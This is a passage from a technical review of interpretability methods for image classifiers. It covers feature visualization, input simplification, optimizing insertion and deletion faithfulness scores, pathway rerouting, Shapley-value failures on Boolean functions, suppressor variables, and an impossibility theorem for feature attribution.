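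Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a whole distribution of images instead of one maximum. Among all distributions with a required average activation, they choose the one closest to the distribution of natural images, $p$. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations. Suppose that 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1, and 1 per cent give 2. With $e^\beta = 10$, the shares become 32, 32 and 36 per cent, so a sample shows weak, medium and strong cases together. Activation maximization would show only the strongest.

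In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared this reweighting with keeping only the points above an activation threshold. At the same average activation, the reweighted distribution was closer to the original, with a distance of 0.31 compared with 0.42 for thresholding, on a scale from 0 to 1. For real images, they sample with a diffusion model, so $p$ is what that model has learned about images, including its mistakes.

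An optimizer can also start from an existing photograph. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses a second network to compress the image into a short code, then changes only the parts of the code tied to the chosen unit. On 100 images, this raised the unit's activation more than a standard version of the same generator did, while keeping the result similar to the original.

### Whether the images inform anyone

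Görgün and colleagues found that when MACO makes an image of a class to explain a network, the network often doesn't assign the image to that class. Their method, VITAL, records how strongly each channel in selected layers responds to real photographs of the class. It then optimizes an image until the channels' responses to it have the same distribution, instead of maximizing the activation. An image with 50 dog noses would not match, because no photograph activates the nose channel in so many places.

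The table shows how often the network under study and CLIP each recognized the intended class. CLIP was not used to make the images.

| Network under study | Images | Recognized by that network | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29% | 13% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 25% | 18% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 90% | 56% |

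CLIP recognized 66 to 69 per cent of real photographs, so VITAL comes close on ResNet50. In a 58-person study, participants describing an image in their own words also came closer to the right class with VITAL.

These tests measure whether an image looks like its class, which is mostly plausibility. VITAL copies the statistics of real photographs of the class, so some resemblance is built in. For inner units, it also weights each response by its estimated relevance to the unit, which should remove grass from the image for a "beak" unit. Its standard images for whole classes don't use this weighting, so they may show features that the network detects but doesn't use to predict the class.

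A stricter test is whether the images help people predict what the network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants guessed which of two photographs would activate a unit more. Optimized images helped them do better than chance, but photographs that strongly activate the unit helped more. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and Borowski (2021) asked participants which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. Participants were right 68 per cent of the time with optimized images and 60 per cent with no images, and simpler kinds of image helped about as much. Both studies predate VITAL, and better images might improve the results.

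In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes optimized images as it processes photographs. They fed Inception-V1 the optimized image for each class and compared the activity in every layer with that for real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, cat photographs resembled the optimized image for "cat" about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce arbitrary optimized images while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

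Geirhos and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest points of a function are not guaranteed to determine the rest of it, either for neural networks in general or for linear functions of two or more variables. The result applies to any method that shows only those points. For example, suppose a unit computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from two pixels between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the maximum is 1 at $(1,1)$ and the minimum is 0 at $(0,0)$. The activation at $(1,0)$ is $w_1$, which could be 0.9 or 0.1 with the same two extreme images. With a single pixel, the extremes determine a linear function completely. This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the images for suggesting hypotheses, though not for confirming them.

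### Keeping only the information the prediction needs

Input simplification replaces the photograph with a simpler one that gets the same prediction. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, measure simplicity with a generative model $G$ that assigns every image a probability. An image $x'$ takes $-\log_2 p_G(x')$ bits to encode, so an image with probability $2^{-1000}$ takes 1,000 bits. Plain images take few bits and detailed ones take many. In outline, their method, SimpleBits, solves

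$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{pred}}(x, x') + L_{\text{grad}}(x, x') - \lambda \log p_G(x').$$

The first term penalizes differences between the predictions for $x$ and $x'$. For the second, SimpleBits copies the network with all its weights scaled down. It then computes which weights it would have to scale back up to recover the original prediction, once using the photograph and once using the simplified image. The two results should agree, so both images have to produce similar outputs through similar parts of the network.

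A mask can only keep or remove parts of an image, whereas SimpleBits can remove the colour or fine texture from the whole image and keep the shapes. Its result may therefore contain few bits of information even if no pixels are blank.

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the idea on images with known distractors, using a version that trains a simplifying network together with the classifier. When each image showed a digit next to a piece of clothing and only the digit mattered, the clothing disappeared from the simplified images. In another test, the classifier had to distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes overlaid on photographs, and the simplified images kept only the tips of the vertical stripes. These are enough for the task, since the absence of a tip implies horizontal stripes, so a simplified image of horizontal stripes shows almost nothing even though the prediction is correct.

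For already trained classifiers, they simplified misclassified photographs, guessed the cause of each error from the result, and then edited the original photograph to test the guess. The edits, which included removing black dots, a treetop and the colour, restored the correct label in all six examples shown. The generative model played no part in this final test because they edited the real photographs. These selected examples show that the procedure can find the cause of an error, but not how often it does.

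## What happens when the faithfulness score is optimized directly

Researchers usually optimize an explanation for one quantity and then judge it by another, often the area under an insertion or deletion curve. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Bjørn Leth Møller, Bulat Ibragimov and Christian Igel argue that if these curves define faithfulness, the principled approach is to optimize the area under them directly. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized the insertion curve with no other constraint and found that the score can rise because the network reaches its answer through a different internal computation.

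### Ranking by choosing the top k

Because the insertion area averages the output over every number of revealed variables, it equals the expected output for a random number $k$. Training can draw a $k$, show the model the top $k$ variables, and adjust the scores $a$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[f(\mathrm{top}_k(a))\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is again the output when only the variables in $S$ keep their actual values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this replaces 50,176 model runs with a few. Møller and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such an estimate. For outputs between 0 and 1, it implies that about 185 random values of $k$ give an estimate within 0.1 of the true area with 95 per cent probability, however many pixels there are. Their method, Ra-NEM, draws only six per image at each training step and relies on the errors averaging out.

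Choosing the top $k$ variables gives no useful gradient, and L2X's softened choice picks variables one at a time, which is too slow when $k$ is in the tens of thousands. Ra-NEM instead uses the "Gumbel top-k trick". It adds an independent random number $g_i$ to each score $a_i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell shape. It then keeps the variables with the $k$ largest sums, which takes a single sort for any $k$. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ variables one after another without replacement, each time with probabilities proportional to $e^{a_i}$. In the door example, if the badge scored $\ln 2$ and the two keys scored 0 each, the badge would be drawn first with probability 1/2.

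The model receives a mask of exact zeros and ones. To compute gradients, Ra-NEM pretends that each mask value was

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i + g_i - t)}},$$

where $t$ is the sum at the cut-off. This curve has a slope of 0.25 at the cut-off and about 0.05 three units away, so training mostly adjusts variables that are close to entering or leaving the top $k$.

In Ra-NEM, a learned explainer, a second network computes the scores from the internal representations of $f$. Each training step fills the hidden pixels with zeros, blur or noise, chosen at random. Since every $k$ counts equally, there is no penalty weight $\lambda$ to choose.

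A single ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of $k+1$ variables always contains the best set of $k$. Møller and colleagues call this condition monotonicity. It fails if we add a worn master pass that opens the door 90 per cent of the time. The best single item is then the pass, with an output of 0.9, but the best pair is the badge and a key, with an output of 1. A ranking that starts with the pass and the badge gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.95. Starting with the badge and a key gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The optimal ranking therefore starts with the pass, so its top two items are not the best pair. Møller and colleagues agree that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who draws a single heat map assumes it. That seems fair, since any single ranking has this weakness.

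Their treatment of deletion is less convincing. They prove that optimizing the insertion curve also optimizes the deletion curve, but their formula removes the least important variables first, while the usual deletion curve removes the most important first. The door rankings showed that rankings with equal insertion areas can have different deletion areas. Ra-NEM's training therefore rewards only sets that preserve the output.

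### How well Ra-NEM scores

These results are for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness is measured as the insertion area minus the deletion area. NEMt is an earlier mask network from the same group.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

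The leads on ResNet50 and the vision transformer were not significant at the paper's 0.001 level. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth of nine methods and sometimes confused foreground with background. Møller and colleagues suspect that this happens because Ra-NEM predicts each map without optimizing it for the specific image. But after 12 to 16 minutes of training, it produces a map in 0.004 seconds, while RISE takes about 13 seconds.

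They also measured how much of the image they had to replace with zeros, starting with the most important pixels, before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, the average was 17 per cent for Ra-NEM and 24 per cent for RISE. On ConvNeXt, it was 21 per cent for Ra-NEM and 44 per cent for RISE. This is better evidence than the main score because Ra-NEM's training never rewarded it for changing a prediction.

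### Other methods that optimize the score

Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier method that optimized these curves directly, though there were some closely related methods. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) made both curves differentiable, but used them to train the model itself so that its explanations would score better. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues cite a 2025 method that searches for the best order of patches for each image. Their own method, AHA, trains an explainer on smoothed versions of both curves.

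Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could produce fine-grained artefacts that exploit the network's weaknesses. AHA therefore ranks square regions during training, on a grid whose size and position change at random. On a vision transformer and the full ImageNet validation set, AHA's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.473, below the best rival's 0.496. Three more optimization steps on each image raised AHA's result to 0.527.

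They also ran a test with a known answer. They fine-tuned the transformer on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it learned to rely on the circle. An AHA explainer trained on the unmodified network at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. As they optimized the score for the new network, the map moved to the circle, so in this case a better score did lead to the true cause.

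*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the components inside a language model. At each step, the method draws a random $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components unchanged, and replaces the activity of the others with their activity on a contrasting input. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, where the runner-up scored 1.95. However, the measure has no upper limit, and a set of components that exactly reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected components often favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and add a second measure that counts only whether the right answer is still preferred.

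### When the score and the explanation come apart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far faithfulness scores can rise while the explanations stay the same. They gave a text classifier a detector that recognized whether an input was a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale missing. Complete texts went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations did not change. For the other two kinds of input, the system returned whichever probability would score best. On movie reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random rationales reached 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored with the ordinary classifier.

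Hsia and colleagues had to change the model to do this. Optimizing an explanation for a fixed model can have a similar effect only if the model already responds oddly to partial inputs. Suppose the lock on our door has a wiring fault and also opens when someone inserts a single key halfway. A search over masks will find $(0, 0.5, 0)$, which opens the door with far less than a badge and a key. This mask does control the output, but the fault played no part when the visitor arrived with all three items. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

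To see how much of it an ordinary network allows, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). It optimizes five masks, which keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels. For a share $s$, the search solves

$$\min_m \; -f(m) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_i m_i - s\,d\Big|,$$

where $f$ is the class score before the network converts it to a probability. The smallest mask comes first. Each larger mask starts from the one before and can only add to it, so the five masks are nested. Their average is the attribution. A pixel that all five masks keep fully scores 1, and a pixel that only the largest keeps scores 0.2. There is no smoothness penalty.

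On 3,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, EQO reached an insertion area of 0.849, compared with the best earlier result of 0.566 from the counterfactual method FG-VCE. Zhang and McMillan measured these areas in the usual way, with each pixel either fully present or absent, so half-visible pixels cannot explain EQO's lead. But EQO's maps consisted of scattered fragments, and its deletion area of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison. That alone is a reason for suspicion, although it does not show what went wrong inside the network.

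### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

In their main test, Zhang and McMillan check whether the insertion score depends on the same internal features as the original prediction. They use the last block of features before the classification step, which has 2,048 channels in ResNet50. For each complete photograph, they switch off the channel whose removal lowers the class probability most, then the next, until the probability has fallen by at least half. They then recompute the insertion curve with these channels off and divide the new area under the curve by the old one. If the ratio is low, the explanation relies on the channels that supported the original prediction.

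The ratio was 0.82 for EQO and between 0.38 and 0.46 for the other methods in the main comparison. Three gradient-based methods with low insertion areas, listed separately, had ratios of 0.34 to 0.39. Multiplying EQO's area by its ratio gives about 0.70, so EQO scored higher with these channels off than FG-VCE did with the network intact.

Two checks on VGG16 support this result. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left about 99 per cent of the score for every method, so the result depends on which channels are switched off, not how many. Zhang and McMillan also varied the layer and the stopping point, and EQO's ratio was at least 0.25 higher than any other method's in all nine combinations.

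### Finding a robin in a black image

Their other test comes from *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced a mask method called FGVis in 2019. The tester runs the method on a completely black image to explain a class such as "robin". The image contains no robin, so a sound method should fail. But the mask blends the black image with a grey fill, so an unconstrained optimizer can use the mask to draw a pattern that the network labels "robin".

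In the 2019 experiment, optimization without a safeguard produced all 998 requested classes on all four networks. Zhang and McMillan request 999 classes in their version and count a success when the requested class becomes the network's top prediction. EQO succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time on AlexNet, 97.1 per cent on ResNet50 and 100 per cent on ConvNeXt, and the other three networks were in between.

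This test shows that the optimizer can create evidence from nothing. It doesn't show that the optimizer did so for a particular photograph, which also contains real evidence. The channel test applies to photographs, so the two tests together make a stronger case than either alone.

### Filtering the gradient

FGVis also introduced a remedy. It treats each unit in the network as a feature detector and assumes that an explanation should contain only features that are in the original image. A unit's activation should therefore stay between zero and its value on that image. FGVis enforces this during optimization by ignoring the gradient through any unit outside its range. This filter reduced the success rate on black images from 100 per cent to at most 0.1 per cent. The mask needed no smoothing, so it could pick out details as fine as the wires of a fence.

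Zhang and McMillan's filter, ClipGrad, is based on the direction of each change:

1. Run the network on the original image and record every unit's activation.
2. Run it on the masked image and compute the gradient of the loss, starting from the last layer.
3. At each unit, check which way the gradient would push the activation. If the push is away from the original value, set that part of the gradient to zero.
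4. Pass what remains back to the layer before, and finally to the mask.

Suppose a unit's activation was 2 on the original image. If it is now 3, ClipGrad blocks a push upwards but allows a push back towards 2, while FGVis blocks both. If it is now 1.5, ClipGrad blocks a push downwards, which FGVis allows. The strict version, called value matching, works this way. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image. In both versions, an activation can still drift because one pixel affects many units.

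These are the results for ResNet50. The fourth column gives the share of the insertion area that remains after channels are removed, and the last column gives the success rate on black images.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Share surviving | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | not tested |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 46% | not tested |
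| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| EQO, value matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser version | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |

ClipGrad brings the dependence on the original channels back to the level of ordinary methods and improves the deletion area, but it lowers the insertion area by 0.22 to 0.26. EQO's lead over FG-VCE in insertion area shrinks from 0.283 to 0.024 with value matching and to 0.060 with the looser version. Most of the lead evidently came from changes that the filter blocks. Some of those changes may have been legitimate, since the filter can't distinguish a better selection of real evidence from an artificial pattern if both push a unit past its original value.

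A one-sided version, which blocks only decreases below the original value, shows why a single test isn't enough. On VGG16 its channel ratio was 0.42, close to that of ordinary methods, yet it produced the requested class from 95.2 per cent of black images.

### How strong the evidence for rerouting is

Both the channel test and ClipGrad take the computation on the original image as the standard. Hiding part of an image always changes the network's activations, and Zhang and McMillan say that their ratio can rank methods but gives no threshold above which an explanation is wrong. The ratio is also ambiguous in a way they don't discuss, because they stop removing channels once the class probability has halved. Other channels that supported the original prediction may remain, and some of EQO's surviving score could come from them. The activations suggest that these channels don't account for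 all of it, since EQO's average squared difference from the original activations in the last block of VGG16 was 3.6, while no other method exceeded 1.2.

Switching channels off also puts the network into states it may never reach on real images. Zhang and McMillan tried replacing each channel with its average value, but this could add information and sometimes gave ratios above 1. They did not try activation patching, which copies in values from a run on another image. In the random-channel check, switching off arbitrary channels did almost no harm, which partly addresses the concern, but removing the most important channels may still disturb the network more.

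The evidence is weaker for transformers. DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, has no comparable channels, so Zhang and McMillan instead hid the image patches that supported the original prediction. EQO kept 45 per cent of its score and value matching 40 per cent. EQO therefore did no worse on this test than two established methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, which kept 47 and 46 per cent. The remaining evidence against EQO on DeiT-Small is its 99.5 per cent success rate on the black images and its larger departure from the original activations.

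The fill may matter too. EQO's advantage over value matching appeared with both a zero fill and a blurred one, and was larger with blur (0.26 against 0.19). Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that a more realistic fill, such as the one in ROAD, might limit rerouting. This is plausible because filling each gap from its neighbours would soften a pattern of isolated dots. AHA still beat its best rival under ROAD, by 0.555 to 0.543. But AHA learns to rank whole regions, so this is weak evidence about an optimizer that can choose single pixels.

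### Whether Ra-NEM reroutes

Nobody has reported running the channel test or the black-image test on Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues did randomize the network's weights, and the correlation between the maps before and after was only 0.05. This shows that Ra-NEM doesn't merely outline the main object regardless of what the network does, but rerouting is still possible because a pattern that exploits a network's weaknesses also depends on its weights.

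Ra-NEM may cause less rerouting than EQO because it must predict its map in one pass, without searching for the weak points of each image, and must cope with three different fills. Removing its top-ranked pixels also destroys the prediction quickly, whereas EQO did badly on deletion. However, Ra-NEM ranks single pixels with no smoothness penalty and learns from the unfiltered gradients of $f$, the conditions that led Schinagl and colleagues to rank regions instead.

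The channel test needs only a finished ranking, so it would be easy to run on Ra-NEM. The black-image test would take more work, because Ra-NEM is trained to explain the class the network already predicts and has no option for choosing a different one.

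## Tests on simple functions and small networks

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a correct explanation of a full-size network's prediction should highlight, but whoever builds a simple function by hand knows how every variable affects its output. If the function has only a few variables, it is also possible to score every candidate explanation and find the one with the best score. This shows whether a wrong explanation came from the objective, which gave it the best score, or from the search, which missed a correct explanation that scored better.

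### Are both keys important?

Even when the function is known, "important" can have several meanings. In the door example, the door opens with the badge and at least one of the two keys. With all three present, removing one key changes nothing, which suggests that neither key matters. But each key belongs to a minimal sufficient set, $\{1,2\}$ or $\{1,3\}$, which suggests that both do. Each key has a Shapley value of 1/6. All three answers describe the lock correctly, so anyone who tests an explanation method has to choose one of them as the ground truth.

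Researchers also disagree about how to calculate Shapley values when variables are correlated. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) discusses the function $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which doesn't use $X_2$. Suppose the two variables are always equal, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and are both 1 in the input. If we fill in a missing variable independently of the other, $X_1$ gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and $X_2$ gets 0. If we infer it from the other, each gets 1/4, because either variable is enough to determine the output. Some researchers prefer the first method because an unused variable always scores zero, while others prefer the second because it measures how much the output depends on the information in each variable.

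### Shapley values on Boolean functions

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They use these labels as the ground truth for judging exact Shapley values, computed with each removed variable equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The main example is a decision tree with four variables. It outputs 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1, like an alarm that sounds when its mute switch is off and exactly one of its three sensors fires. In the input being explained, all four variables are 0 and the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether or not the mute is on, so the only minimal sufficient set is $\{2,3,4\}$ and the mute switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.172 and each sensor has −0.120, so ranking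 the variables by absolute value puts the irrelevant one first.

The switch gets a positive score because the alarm sounds for 3 of the 16 possible inputs but for 3 of the 8 in which the mute is off, so knowing that the mute is off makes the alarm more likely to sound. This does not explain why the alarm is silent. A defender of Shapley values could say that readers can already see this from the positive sign. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, and they found other functions in which an irrelevant variable outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

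They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four Boolean variables. Their percentages count a function as affected if the problem occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all function-input pairs for which the problem occurs.

| Problem | Functions affected | Pairs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
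| An irrelevant variable outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant variable scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant variable outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.6% | 1% |
| An irrelevant variable outranks all others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most common problem is often mild. Suppose a visitor brings both keys but no badge. The door stays shut without the badge, so the keys are irrelevant. Each key still gets a Shapley value of 1/24, but the badge gets −11/24, so few readers would be misled. Wrong rankings are more serious, but they affect only about one pair in ten, and there is no reason to expect a random Boolean function to resemble a trained network.

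*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with these problems exist for any number of variables from three or four upwards. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more such functions.

The scores in these examples are exact, so more computation would not correct them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to the value function, the rule that assigns a value to each set of known variables. The usual rule assigns the average output when those variables are fixed. If we instead assign 1 to sufficient sets and 0 to all others, the mute switch scores 0 and each sensor scores 1/3. This rule meets the requirement in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that a score be zero exactly when the variable is irrelevant. For neural networks, however, determining which sets are sufficient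 requires a verifier.

Estimating Shapley values adds a separate error. Marques-Silva and Huang cite experiments from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that suggest little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of SHAP, the standard software for estimating them. A better estimator could fix this mismatch, but its rankings would then be closer to the ones above, which come from exact Shapley values.

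### Variables that only cancel noise

A variable can help a model predict something it is unrelated to. Suppose $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ is the class to predict, either −1 or 1, and $\eta$ is noise. The variable $x_2$ carries no information about $z$, but $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A good model therefore corrects for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

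Wilming and colleagues therefore require an important variable to have a statistical relationship with the target. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, so $d = 64$. The class affected blobs of pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the class signal was strong.

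The main measure is the probability that a pixel related to the class is ranked above one that isn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off at around 0.6 even with a strong signal. SHAP did moderately well. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right of the image, which contained only the distractor and noise, than to the lower left, which contained the class signal without the distractor.

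Four methods came close to a perfect score. The simplest, Pattern, computes the covariance between each variable and the model's output. In the two-variable example, the output is $z$, which is unrelated to $x_2$, so $x_2$ scores zero. All four methods use statistics of the training data. Wilming and colleagues noticed that two of them produced maps for a single image that barely resembled the image and closely matched the average map for the dataset. These maps show where the class signal usually is, but they don't explain the prediction for that particular image.

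Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-variable version, so the results involve no search or sampling error. If the noise in the two variables has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier are in the ratio

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

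For one setting in the paper, $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is about 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative variable's. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Counterfactuals also change the suppressor. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(3, 2)$, the nearest point on the decision boundary is $(2.5, 2.5)$, so both variables change by the same amount.

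Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The model does use $x_2$, and a score of zero would hide that. Wilming and colleagues found that pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, also assigns importance to the suppressor, so an explanation that left it out would tend to score lower on faithfulness. Someone checking whether a model uses a patient's sex needs the non-zero score, but someone looking for causes of the disease needs a different method, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of this model would mislead them.

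The XAI-TRIS benchmarks, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, extend this approach to three kinds of image problem that a linear classifier can't solve, using three network architectures. The informative pixels are again known by design. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. An edge detector never runs the network, so a method that can't beat one has shown little about what the network learned. But these benchmarks also define the correct pixels from the data rather than from the network, so some of the "false positives" may be pixels that the network uses.

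### Optimizing for one property at a time

Which explanation should count as correct also depends on what people will use it for. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built three functions for which faithfulness, sparsity and robustness conflict. Robustness here means that similar inputs get similar explanations.

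The first function has three inputs. The third input determines whether the function compares the first or the second with 0.5. The second function adds a fast wave to a straight line for each input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \big(5 \sin(20 x_i) + w_i x_i\big).$$

The third function uses one of four sets of weights, depending on its first input. The paper lists five inputs for the second function and ten for the third, but the weights it prints have four and eleven entries, respectively.

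For each function, Nofshin and colleagues looked for the most faithful linear explanation of each of four kinds: unrestricted, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. The goals conflict on the wave function. For an input with $w_i = 20$, the slope is $100\cos(20x_i) + 20$, which ranges from −80 to 120, so a locally faithful explanation can be strongly negative despite the upward trend. When $x_i$ increases by one unit, the trend adds 20 and the oscillation can subtract at most 10, so the robust explanation, which follows the trend, gives the right direction for a large change in the input.

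They first tested the explanations on three tasks with simulated users, which were decision trees with at most two levels of questions, trained on ten examples. Faithful explanations worked best for checking whether the function used a forbidden input. Robust explanations worked best for predicting whether a change would raise or lower the output of the wave function. Faithful and sparse explanations worked equally well for predicting the output of the first function, but sparse ones did better when the simulated user could use only the two largest scores.

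They then gave the tasks to people, and 156 passed the comprehension checks, about ten in each condition. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Among all participants, 7 of these were statistically significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Among the better-performing half in each condition, 13 of the 17 held, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose those participants by the same scores they were comparing.

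Nofshin and colleagues often used their knowledge of the function to write down the best explanation directly. When they instead treated a function as unknown, drew random attributions and kept the best, the resulting explanations were too similar to represent different properties. The objectives had distinct solutions, but random sampling didn't find them, even with so few inputs.

The most faithful explanation of the first function also depends on how large a change to the inputs is considered. Nofshin and colleagues describe the function as relying on one input at a time, so the most faithful explanation highlights that input. This is correct for small changes. But the third input determines which of the others affects the output, so a large change to it can reverse the output.

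### Patches built to have no effect

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues built tests with known answers for a full-size network trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of random noise and optimized two patches of pixels, one to raise the output for class A and the other to raise the output for class B. They also penalized any effect of the second patch on the class A output, whether or not the first patch was present. A good explanation of the class A output should therefore assign no importance to the second patch.

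They generated 1,000 such images and measured how much of the attribution fell on the second patch. Zero is the ideal score.

| Method | Score for the patch with no effect |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.84 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network. The exact Shapley value of a variable that never affects the output is zero, but Khakzar and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP's approximation breaks this rule.

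According to the paper, its framework guarantees that the patch has no effect, but this is only approximately true. Removing patches that should not have mattered still changed the output by about 7 per cent on average. The optimizer also tested the patch only as a whole. Some of its pixels may raise the output for class A while others lower it by the same amount. In that case, a method that scores single pixels would be right to give them non-zero scores. The low scores for extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM are therefore more informative than the high scores for the gradient.

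In a second experiment, which recreates the example of the two keys, Khakzar and colleagues optimized two patches so that either one alone produces the same output as both together. They wanted a method to credit both patches, so they measured the correlation between the two patches' scores across images. Extremal perturbations had a correlation of −0.68, the lowest of the nine methods, because they usually highlighted only one patch. This follows from the objective, since the smallest region that preserves the output contains only one patch.

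In a third experiment, the image contained only a patch for class A, and the task was to explain the output for class B. Most methods, including extremal perturbations, still tended to highlight the patch, with Grad-CAM the main exception. The mask in extremal perturbations must cover a fixed share of the image, so it highlights some region even when the image contains no evidence for the class.

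### The impossibility theorem

All these tests find particular failures, whereas Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider someone who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds when one variable $x_j$ changes by up to $\delta$. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

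The theorem has four premises:

1. The attribution is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the reference inputs.
2. It is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The variable is continuous, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes in question.
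4. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet the first two premises, but the gradient and LIME generally don't. The theorem doesn't cover masks or sufficient sets, nor does it cover the door example, whose variables take only two values.

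The proof builds two models that behave differently near $x$ but have the same score. Suppose there is one variable, with $x = 0$, a reference of 1, and changes of up to 0.1. Near zero, the first model is $f(x) = x$ and the second is $f(x) = -x$. Beyond 0.1, each follows a straight line to −1 at the reference. By completeness, both models have a score of $f(0) - f(1) = 1$, although near zero one output rises with $x$ and the other falls. If we add variables that both models ignore, linearity keeps this score the same. We can also give a model any score by changing its value at the reference, while leaving it unchanged near zero.

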